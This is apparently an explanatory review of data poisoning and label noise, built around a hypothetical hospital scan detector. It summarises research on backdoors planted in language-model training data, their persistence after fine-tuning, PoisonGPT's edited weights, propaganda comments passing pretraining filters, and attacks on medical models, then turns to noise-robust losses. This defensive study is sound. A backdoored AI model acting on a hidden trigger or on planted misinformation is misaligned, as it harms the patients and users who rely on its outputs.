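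Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When all the planted examples came at the start, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the misbehaviour worked even faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did, and a hospital that doesn't know what its attacker wants could not choose the corrective examples as well.

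Other experiments disagree about whether backdoors survive later training. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors planted in pretraining to make a model produce gibberish survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they inserted theirs after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that starts in pretraining and survives realistic safety training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the behaviours they planted in pretraining were simple. A backdoor that acts only in a complicated situation, such as an agent that misuses its access during one kind of task, might take many more examples.

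### Broad damage depends on the share

An attacker who instead wants to make a model worse at everything must use planted examples to move weights that clean examples also move. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied this kind of harm in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*.

The simplest version of their argument uses a single weight, θ. If a share ε of the data is planted, training minimises

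(1 − ε) × (average loss on clean data) + ε × (average loss on planted data).

Let θ₀ be the best value for clean data, H the curvature of the clean loss there (how strongly clean data resist a change) and g the slope of the planted loss at that point. For small ε, the weight settles where the two forces balance, at a distance of about εg/H from θ₀. At θ₀ the error on clean cases is at its lowest, so a small shift d in either direction raises it by about ½Gd², where G is the curvature of that error. The damage is therefore about

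½G(εg/H)²,

which is proportional to ε². If the clean data double and the number of planted examples stays the same, the share halves and the damage falls to a quarter.

Real models followed a more complicated rule. Halder and colleagues trained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and mixed in documents that contained a trigger followed by either random bytes or a French translation. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and training budget, and evaluated both on clean text only. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ, where the exponent a was usually not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training, and at the end of the planned training budget both were higher for larger models.

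A fractional exponent provably can't arise as long as the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum. A proposed explanation for fractional exponents involves rare but informative honest examples. In a regression model simple enough to solve exactly, the size of an honest example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so very large ones are rare but not negligible. The learner caps the influence of each example at a level τ. Lowering τ discards information from the rare honest examples, but raising it gives the planted examples more influence.

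The best compromise depends on how much clean data there is for each feature the model must learn. If each feature has only a few clean examples, a planted example has its full effect, causing an error of about τ in the feature it affects, and ε determines only how many features are affected. The damage then has the form Kτ^(−q) + Cετ², and the best τ makes it proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If every feature has many clean examples, they dilute the effect of the planted ones. The damage then has the form (Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)², and the best τ makes it proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

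With q = 2, those exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the planted share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage tenfold when clean data are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful. These results are exact only for the regression model. Applying them to language models requires further assumptions about how training proceeds. The experiments also used larger planted shares than backdoor studies did.

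This is consistent with the 250-document result because the two teams measured different things. Halder and colleagues measured error on clean test text, which contains no trigger, so a backdoor can work perfectly without affecting that error. The impossibility theorems of the previous section also concern error on honest cases, which is why they are stated in terms of a share. If the hospital's archive grew to a million genuine scans, the attacker's 50 would do much less general damage, but the model would still learn about the mark only from them.

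### Planted opinions in public comments

Attackers must also get their documents into the training set, which is difficult because developers discard most of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites would get through. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 sampled web pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that held them then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page.

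At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. This comparison favours the attacker, because the planted comments averaged 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish or trigger-related text. The team also posted nothing on live sites, whose spam defences might stop many attempts, and tested only one set of filters.

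To measure what such comments do to a model, they then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short exchanges favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The planted text made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the tokens. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to a new statement praising the promoted name than to the same statement with the two names swapped.

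At the 0.1 per cent rate, the effect on base models, meaning models straight from pretraining, was nearly the same at every size, between 18.6 and 20.7 percentage points. At 0.001 per cent it grew with size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. A fixed share gives a larger model more planted text, because it trains on more text overall (here about 40 tokens per parameter). Sorting some of the results by the approximate number of planted tokens removes most of the difference between sizes:

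| Planted tokens | Model size | Planted share | Shift towards the promoted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001 per cent | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01 per cent | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001 per cent | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001 per cent | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1 per cent | 18.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01 per cent | 18.7 points |

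Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate the number of planted examples from their share of the training data, but the results fit the idea that narrow effects depend on the number. The target here is a narrow topic rather than a trigger, and ordinary web text probably contains few direct comparisons of the two names to counteract the planted examples. The effect also levels off at about 20 points, which explains why it looks independent of size at the highest rate.

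Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of helpful answers, removed much of the bias, and more of it in larger models. At the 0.1 per cent rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points (about 40 per cent), while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0 (14 per cent). The 709-million-parameter model kept only 0.9 points, so the decline with size was not perfectly steady. Each score is based on only 20 test comparisons for each pair of names, so gaps of a point or two mean little. At the 0.001 per cent rate, the initial shift was smaller, and the largest model kept about a fifth of it.

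This conflicts with Hubinger and colleagues' finding that backdoors are more persistent in larger models. But Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, which ordinary instruction tuning may alter more easily than a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

### Medical language models

There is less direct evidence from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the medical text used to train a language model. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when medical misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a hospital relying on them would have had no warning.

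Alber and colleagues also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It flagged 91.9 per cent of the unsafe responses, and 81.3 per cent of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

Some medical subjects may be easier to corrupt than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often medical terms occur in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Few genuine passages would therefore contradict a false claim about an obscure drug. We cannot tell from the overall rise of 4.8 per cent whether models learned false claims about rare subjects more readily, or from a single planted share whether the same number of false articles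 would do as much harm in a dataset ten times as large.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, describes two further risks for hospitals that adapt an existing model. An attacker can add examples that mention a chosen word to the instruction-tuning data, which changes how the model responds on that subject. An attacker can also edit the model's weights directly and publish the altered version for others to download. The makers of PoisonGPT did this with the open model GPT-J, which then spread misinformation about selected subjects. Checking the training data would not have exposed the edit, because the attack involved no planted examples.

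## The argument that large, well-labelled datasets are not enough for high-stakes use

A hospital with enough money could try to avoid most of these problems by hiring specialists to label every scan, checking their work and collecting scans until the archive was enormous. Many researchers doubt that this would suffice where mistakes are costly. MIT CSAIL's *Reliable and Robust Machine Learning*, a project page last updated in 2020, puts the view briefly: high-stakes use makes worst-case rather than average performance "the chief design goal", and models must withstand corruption "whether benign or malicious in nature". The page gives no evidence, so the supporting argument has to come from other work. It has five premises:

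1. Expert labels are scarce, and experts disagree.
2. Datasets still contain errors after experts have checked them.
3. Rare cases stay rare as a collection grows.
4. Average accuracy hides the failures that cost most.
5. Larger collections need more sources, and nobody can vet them all.

The conclusion is that the training method itself must tolerate bad data. Some of these five premises are much stronger than others, and someone could accept them all and still prefer a different remedy.

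### Scarce experts who disagree

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, note that large-scale annotation may be unattainable for tasks that need expert knowledge. If a specialist takes three minutes per scan, labelling a hospital's 10,000 scans once takes 500 hours. Getting three opinions on each of a million scans would take 150,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one specialist.

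Extra opinions also help least with difficult diagnoses, where the hospital most needs them. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, published by Joann Elmore and colleagues in 2015, compared 115 pathologists' diagnoses with the consensus of a panel of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus in 75 per cent of their readings. The rate was 96 per cent for invasive cancer but only 48 per cent for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. The panel members, working independently, had all agreed on the diagnosis in only 75 per cent of cases.

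Suppose the hospital asks three radiologists to read each diseased scan and records the majority opinion. As before, each reader misses 45 per cent of the 500 early lesions and 5 per cent of the other 1,500 diseased scans, which gives 300 errors with one reader. If the readers err independently, with probability q, the majority is wrong with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

The majority label is wrong for 0.7 per cent of the easier scans, or about 11 errors instead of 75. For early lesions it is wrong 42.5 per cent of the time, or about 213 errors instead of 225. Tripling the labour removes only a quarter of the errors, and almost all that remain are on early lesions. If each reader missed a certain kind of lesion 60 per cent of the time, the majority would miss it 65 per cent of the time. Real readers probably do worse than this formula suggests, because a faint lesion is hard for all of them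 to see.

The premise holds for borderline cases but not for every medical task. A hospital can sometimes take its labels from later events instead of opinions, for instance by checking which patients developed the disease within two years.

### Errors that survive checking

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) provide the standard evidence on curated data in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. For each one, they trained a model and used it to predict labels for examples outside its training data. They estimated how many recorded labels were wrong from the model's disagreements with them, then flagged that many examples, starting with those where another label scored furthest above the recorded one. Five paid online workers reviewed each flagged example, though for the two largest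 collections they reviewed only a random sample. A recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers endorsed it.

On average, about half of the flagged labels were errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the ten collections, ranging from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. These rates are minimums because nobody reviewed the examples that the method had not flagged.

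In ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8 per cent. They agreed on a single replacement for 1,428 of these and reached no majority on 598. For the rest, most workers saw both of the suggested objects or neither. Many of the rejected labels therefore reflect ambiguous pictures rather than clear mistakes, and the workers were not specialists.

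Small error rates may do little harm. If 3.3 per cent of labels in a two-class task were flipped at random, Angluin and Laird's formula would require only about 15 per cent more data. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the test labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) left the ranking of models unchanged. But the mistakes they found were mostly systematic, and models can learn systematic mistakes. A tiger, for example, is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". On the mislabelled examples, larger models predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

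Recent audits of harder material have found far more errors, even though experts had written or vetted it. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, some of them research-level. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, the group released a corrected version, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

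SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which software tests determine whether a model's solution is correct. Three software engineers independently reviewed each task before it was included. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of the 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for extra features that were not part of the task.

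Those 138 tasks were not a random sample. About 82 of them were flawed, which is 16 per cent of the full set if none of the other 362 tasks is flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

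All of these are test sets, and a faulty software test is a different kind of error from a misread scan, so the rates don't measure how many labels in a medical archive are wrong. They do show that review by several experts doesn't guarantee a low error rate, and that errors can be concentrated among the hardest items. There is less evidence on training data. Three of the collections Northcutt and colleagues studied had no separate test set, so they searched the whole of each and estimated error rates of 1.5, 3.9 and 10.1 per cent.

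A dataset can also be flawed when every label is right. Müller (2022), in *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, describes such a flaw in ASVspoof 2019, a leading collection of real and computer-generated speech for training deepfake detectors. The length of the silence at the start of a recording strongly indicated whether the speech was genuine. The test recordings had the same flaw, so detectors could score well by measuring the silence, and researchers overestimated them for years. The organisers later confirmed the problem by repeating their baseline tests with and without the silence.

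### Rare cases and the averages that hide them

The third premise is true of the proportion of rare cases but not of their number. If the hospital's archive grew tenfold, the 40 scans of its rare tumour would become about 400, still 0.4 per cent of the total. But a model learns more from 400 correct examples than from 40, so a larger archive does help with rare disease, though building one takes a lot of work. To collect 1,000 scans of that tumour, the hospital would need about 250,000 scans in all, and specialists would have to read every one unless a cheaper test could pick out the likely candidates. The hospital could instead ask specialist centres for their cases, but it would then rely on more outside sources.

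Testing the model also requires many scans. To be 95 per cent confident that its detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of these tumours, the hospital would need the detector to find 299 in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. At the tumour's natural frequency, a test set would need about 75,000 scans to include that many. A perfect record on 40 tumours rules out only miss rates above about 7 per cent. These figures also assume correct test labels, which the hospital does not have.

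Average accuracy makes such failures easy to overlook. Over 10,000 scans, the detector that misses all 40 rare tumours but makes no other errors has an error rate of only 0.4 per cent, while a second detector that finds every tumour but raises 100 false alarms has an error rate of 1 per cent. If a missed tumour does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the first detector does 40 times as much harm as the second, despite its higher average accuracy.

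A hospital can solve that problem without a new training method by weighting each error by how serious its consequences are and reporting results separately for each disease and patient group. Worst-case design, as MIT CSAIL describes it, is a stronger requirement, and the case for it depends on whether there is an attacker. Reporting by group works only for the groups that the test's designers thought to include. An attacker can choose a trigger that appears in none of the test scans, so the tests would miss the backdoor, as standard benchmarks did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Better measurement may be enough for accidental errors and known rare diseases, but it isn't enough for backdoors, because the hospital does not know which trigger to test for.

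### Sources that nobody can vet

Developers can download large, ready-made datasets for popular tasks. Müller observes that for less common tasks, they often have to gather data from untrusted parties, scrape it from the web or pay people to create it. He lists four ways this can go wrong: the developers sample unrepresentative cases, an attacker interferes with the sampling, annotators make mistakes, or an attacker plants wrongly labelled examples.

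Adding sources raises the chance that at least one of them is hostile. Suppose each outside clinic independently has a 1 per cent chance of harbouring an attacker or being hacked. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 10 per cent with ten clinics and 63 per cent with 100. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for a backdoor in a language model hardly depends on the amount of clean data. If detectors for scans behave similarly, a larger archive would do little to dilute what one bad clinic contributes, and a hospital would increase its risk of a backdoor by adding clinics.

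A hospital network that uses only its own scanners and staff can build a large archive without taking on this risk, so the fifth premise applies to open collections, not to all large ones. Web text is the clearest case, because nobody can read the billions of words in a pretraining dataset.

Even closed collections suffer from problems that begin long before labelling. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners who worked in high-stakes fields such as health in India, the United States and East and West Africa. The practitioners described "data cascades", in which an early problem with the data compounds through later stages and causes harm that often becomes visible only once the system is in use. Of the 53, 92 per cent had experienced at least one. The sample was small and the practitioners were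 reporting their own experience, so the figure is not a failure rate for AI projects in general. Sambasivan and colleagues judged many cascades avoidable and recommended valuing and funding careful data work. Their study supports the argument that size is not enough, but they proposed improving the data rather than using training methods that tolerate bad data.

### The case for ordinary training

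Rolnick and colleagues provide striking evidence that neural networks can cope with bad labels unaided. They took correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. On MNIST, a standard network still classified 91 per cent of clean test digits correctly with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, with ten, accuracy was 85 per cent. On ImageNet, with five, the network's top five guesses included the right answer 70 per cent of the time.

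At the highest noise level on MNIST, the correct label appeared about 11 times for every 101 images of a given digit, and each of the nine wrong labels appeared about ten times. The network could still learn because each random label had a one-in-ten chance of being correct, and the wrong labels largely cancelled out, leaving a small, consistent push towards the right answer.

In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed about the same until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. This is encouraging for real datasets, where people tend to confuse similar classes.

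Training with more label noise requires more data. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The full training set therefore had to grow from 22,000 examples to 510,000. Ninety per cent is also low for MNIST, on which ordinary networks trained with clean labels exceed 99 per cent, and would be low for a diagnostic tool.

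Rolnick and colleagues also assume that mistakes depend on the true class and not on the particular image, and they explicitly exclude an adversary. The first assumption fails for the hospital's early lesions. If radiologists missed some kind of lesion 60 per cent of the time, "healthy" would be its most common label, and a model trained on a larger archive would only learn the mistake more firmly. The difference between random and systematic errors also explains an apparent conflict with Northcutt and colleagues. Larger networks did better in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, where the errors were random, but were more likely to reproduce the systematic errors in ImageNet.

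Pretraining weakens the claim that expert labels are too scarce. A network can first learn general features from unlabelled images and then learn the task from a few labelled ones. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), Ting Chen and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet without labels, then trained it further with labels for only 1 per cent of the images, about 13 per class. The right answer was among the network's top five guesses 85.8 per cent of the time. A hospital that needs fewer labels can have several specialists discuss each one. But it would still need the 299 tumours to test the model, and if it downloads a pretrained model, it depends on training data that it never saw.

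### Whether robust training is worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) object more to the argument's conclusion than to its premises. They argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for models that resist attack, because attacks are unlikely or other protections work better.

An earlier draft, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), includes a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its predictions that an attacker targets, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is no less accurate under attack than at other times. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

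z = Ap.

If a standard model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of predictions are attacked, the robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05 per cent. If attackers target one prediction in 10,000, its accuracy must be less than a hundredth of a percentage point below the standard model's. Including the extra cost of training the robust model would weaken the case for it further.

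Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs r times as much, the same comparison gives

z = rpA/(1 − p + rp).

When r is 1,000 and p is one in 10,000, the robust model can lose 8.6 points of accuracy and still break even. Whether it is worth using therefore depends almost entirely on how common attacks are and how much damage they do, and a hospital has little evidence on either.

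For poisoning, Raff and colleagues put p at about zero. They rate such attacks "unrealistic" when the attacker knows little or only part of how the system works, and "impractical" when the attacker would need to know everything. They say these ratings reflect their own judgement. They looked for documented cases of an attacker without full knowledge poisoning a real system, and found none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because victims may never notice a backdoor.

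Raff and colleagues' argument about motives is more persuasive, particularly for hospitals. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record, which takes less effort than manipulating a model. Criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Raff and colleagues also argue that an attacker who must change a large amount of data would do better to put that effort elsewhere. The experiments with 250 planted documents weaken that point for language models, though they appeared after the 2023 draft.

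Raff and colleagues propose protecting the data instead of the learner. The hospital could attach a cryptographic signature to each scan and its label, so that it could detect any later change to either. It could also have several people label each scan, keep old versions of the archive to return to, and have specialists recheck a random sample of the model's predictions. They concede that signatures do not stop an attacker who alters a scan before anyone labels it or who gets hired as a labeller. The 50 planted scans would carry valid signatures if they had arrived through the normal intake.

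The cost model was designed for evasion, where training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. A method that only filters or down-weights suspicious training examples may need much less, which would make it worthwhile at a lower rate of attack. The argument also concerns only attackers. Even if nobody poisons the hospital's archive, it still contains the 300 diseased scans the radiologists marked healthy and the 200 healthy scans they marked diseased.

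Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for some organisations. Governments face opponents with great resources, and attackers can gain large rewards from targeting banks. Companies that supply models to others are also at risk, because an attacker who compromises one supplier can reach all its customers.

### Comparing the threats

Müller tried to compare errors and attacks on a single scale by multiplying the probability of each threat by the damage it does. He sorted the threats into three groups:

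| Threat | Probability | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised attacks, such as those on active learning | Low | High |
| Data poisoning of ordinary training sets | Medium | Medium |
| Labelling mistakes and other data errors | High | Often thought low, but can be severe |

In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label next. An attacker who controls that choice wastes the annotators' time. Müller concludes that the product is roughly the same for all three groups and that they deserve equal attention from researchers. In March 2022 he searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and found 180 results for "data poisoning" and 41 for "mislabelled data".

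The comparison is only a rough guide. Müller placed the threats by judgement, without measured frequencies, and he defines damage as the human effort and computing time needed to repair the results, which leaves out harm such as a missed cancer. He also says that data errors are very common and sometimes severe. If so, the product of their frequency and severity should be higher than that of the other groups. For a hospital that counts harm to patients, this is a reason to deal with labelling mistakes first, unless it has a particular reason to expect an attack.

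The likely damage also depends on what the model predicts. In Müller's comparison of the strongest published attacks, attackers who planted 2 to 4 per cent of the data more than doubled the error of models that predict a quantity. In a classification task, planting 5 per cent lowered accuracy only from 95 to 92 per cent. An attacker can change a recorded quantity to an extreme value, but can only swap one class for another. By this measure, a model that recommends drug doses is more vulnerable than one that marks scans as diseased or healthy.

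### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest when correct examples are scarce, outsiders can contribute data, and rare errors do serious harm. A detector for the hospital's rare tumour, trained on scans from many clinics, meets all three conditions. A language model that gives medical advice meets the last two, and also meets the first for obscure drugs. A bank's fraud detector may have plenty of data, but fraudsters generate some of that data and profit from the detector's mistakes.

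The argument does not hold for a system that sorts holiday photographs or reads the digits on parcels. Training examples are plentiful, most mistakes do little harm and somebody usually notices them, and few attackers would gain anything. Rolnick and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training would work in such systems despite a good deal of careless labelling.

The hospital's detector for the common disease falls in between. If all the scans come from its own machines and later tests confirm most of the diagnoses, a large archive with ordinary security and separate results for each patient group may be good enough. If the labels are only radiologists' opinions, the early lesions remain a problem however large the archive is, and the hospital needs either a training method that allows for labelling mistakes or a small set of scans with carefully checked labels. Opening the archive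 to outside clinics adds the risk of planted scans, which a method designed for honest mistakes may not detect.

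## Learning from mislabelled examples

If the hospital knows how often its radiologists make each kind of mistake, it can allow for those mistakes in training without finding a single one of them. The rates form a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class:

| True class | Recorded as diseased | Recorded as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.85 | 0.15 |
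| Healthy | 0.025 | 0.975 |

### Correcting the loss

Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how badly each prediction fits its label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln u, where u is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If a detector puts the chance of disease at 90 per cent, its loss is 0.11 when the label is "diseased" and 2.30 when the label is "healthy".

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, constructed a corrected loss that random mistakes leave unchanged on average. Let a be the ordinary loss if the label is "diseased" and b the loss if it is "healthy". Let ρ be the share of diseased scans marked healthy and σ the share of healthy scans marked diseased. The corrected losses are

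recorded as diseased: [(1 − σ)a − ρb] / (1 − ρ − σ)

recorded as healthy: [(1 − ρ)b − σa] / (1 − ρ − σ).

With the hospital's rates, the denominator is 0.825. A scan recorded as diseased gets a loss of 1.18a − 0.18b, and a scan recorded as healthy gets 1.03b − 0.03a. A scan that is truly diseased has an 85 per cent chance of the first and a 15 per cent chance of the second, so its expected loss is

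0.85(1.18a − 0.18b) + 0.15(1.03b − 0.03a).

Before rounding, the coefficients of a add up to 1.0045 − 0.0045 = 1 and the terms in b cancel, which leaves a, the loss the scan would have had with its correct label. The same sum for a healthy scan gives b. So in a large enough archive, the model with the lowest corrected loss also has the lowest loss on clean labels.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. In Natarajan and colleagues' error bound, the part that shrinks with more data is multiplied by a factor that grows with 1/(1 − ρ − σ). If both rates equal η, this expression becomes 1/(1 − 2η), and its square appears in Angluin and Laird's sample size. For the hospital, the square is about 1.5.

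A second method from the same paper only reweights the mistakes. Ordinary training on the hospital's labels favours "healthy", because a scan is more likely to be recorded as diseased than healthy only if its true chance of disease is above 57.6 per cent. Weighting errors on scans recorded as diseased by 0.5625, and errors on the others by 0.4375, moves the threshold back to 50 per cent. This also corrects the ranking of the two models compared earlier, one that missed disease in 1 per cent of all scans and one that raised false alarms on 0.8 per cent. Each percentage point of either error now adds 0.41 points to the weighted score, so the more accurate model ranks first.

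Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the corrected loss to any number of classes. They called it backward correction because it undoes the noise by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the matrix. They also analysed forward correction, which adds the expected noise to the model's prediction. If the detector puts the probability of disease at p, the probability that the radiologists record "diseased" is

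0.85p + 0.025(1 − p),

and training compares that figure with the recorded label. At p = 0.9 it is about 77 per cent, so the loss for a "healthy" label falls from 2.30 to 1.46. Even complete certainty of disease costs no more than 1.90 when the label is "healthy", because the matrix already allows for such mistakes.

Patrini and colleagues proved that, for a flexible enough network with unlimited data, minimising the forward-corrected loss on noisy labels gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean labels. This guarantee is weaker than the backward method's, which covers the loss of every model and not only the best one, but forward correction usually worked better. In one test on CIFAR-10, they changed 60 per cent of the labels in five classes to a similar class, such as trucks to cars. Cross-entropy reached 53.6 per cent accuracy on clean test images, backward correction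 74.3 and forward correction 87.6, compared with 90.1 for cross-entropy without added noise. Each figure comes from a single run.

They suspected that inverting the matrix, or the altered shape of the loss, made the backward version harder to train. The hospital example illustrates one way this can happen. When the detector gives a 90 per cent chance of disease to a scan recorded as diseased, the backward-corrected loss is 1.18 × 0.11 − 0.18 × 2.30, or about −0.29. The loss falls without limit as the prediction approaches certainty, so a network that can memorise its labels can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in them.

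Memorisation undermines forward correction too, as Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) pointed out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. The proof concerns averages over many labels for the same kind of scan, but each scan has only one label, and the loss on that scan is lowest when the network predicts that label with certainty. On the hospital's 10,000 scans, a perfect detector has an average forward-corrected loss of 0.18, while a network that has memorised every label, including all 500 mistakes, has a loss of 0.05. Noisy labels imply a minimum loss that a model can achieve without memorising them, so *Label Noise* (2023) proposes that training should not push the loss below that minimum.

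### Estimating the matrix, and when one matrix is not enough

A hospital can estimate the matrix by having specialists recheck a sample of scans. Patrini and colleagues also gave a method that uses only the noisy labels. They train an ordinary network and, for each class, find the example the network assigns to it most confidently. If that example certainly belongs to the class, any probability the network gives to other labels must reflect labelling mistakes. If the network gives an unmistakably diseased scan an 85 per cent chance of being labelled "diseased", that implies an error rate of 15 per cent.

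The method assumes that mistakes depend only on the true class, but at the hospital they also depend on the type of disease. Radiologists miss 45 per cent of early lesions and only 5 per cent of other disease. An unmistakable case would come from the second group, so the method would estimate a miss rate of about 5 per cent instead of 15.

Backward correction can fail even when the matrix gives the exact average error rates. Suppose the radiologists missed 60 per cent of the 500 early lesions and no other diseased scans. They would still make 300 mistakes among 2,000 diseased scans, so the matrix would be the same. But the expected backward-corrected loss for an early lesion would be 0.45a + 0.55b, so the model would still learn to call it healthy.

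Estimation is even harder with many classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Patrini and colleagues again moved 60 per cent of labels to similar classes. Forward correction reached 68.4 per cent accuracy with the true matrix but 15.9 per cent with an estimated one, below the 17.1 per cent of uncorrected training. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, they estimated the matrix from labels that people had checked, and forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.8 per cent.

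### Losses that need no error rates

Some losses tolerate random mistakes without any matrix. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant C. Suppose a label is wrong with probability η and every wrong label is equally likely. If R is a model's average loss on clean labels, the wrong labels together contribute C − R, shared among k − 1 classes. The average loss on noisy labels is therefore

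(1 − η)R + η(C − R)/(k − 1) = Cη/(k − 1) + [1 − ηk/(k − 1)]R.

The first term is the same for every model, and the factor in square brackets is positive when η is below (k − 1)/k, so noise below that level leaves the ranking of models unchanged. With ten classes, the ranking holds as long as fewer than 90 per cent of labels are wrong. With two classes and a loss that simply counts errors, C is 1 and the formula becomes Angluin and Laird's identity, η + (1 − 2η)R.

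Mean absolute error, which adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label, meets this condition. It equals 2 − 2u, so for two classes the losses always add up to 2. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition, because its two losses add up to 1.39 when the detector is undecided, 2.41 at 90 per cent confidence and 4.62 at 99 per cent.

For two classes, one of Ghosh and colleagues' theorems also covers error rates that vary from scan to scan, provided the rate is below one half for every scan. If some model has zero loss on clean labels, it also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones. Otherwise, the learned model's loss on clean labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2η) times the lowest possible, where η is now the highest error rate for any scan. At 45 per cent, the rate for early lesions, the limit is ten times.

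In their experiments with 60 per cent random label noise, training with mean absolute error gave 98.0 per cent accuracy on MNIST, against 58.9 with cross-entropy, and 53.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 30.8. But mean absolute error can make training very hard. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, it reached at most 38.3 per cent accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data with mean absolute error, but 39.9 per cent after seven with cross-entropy.

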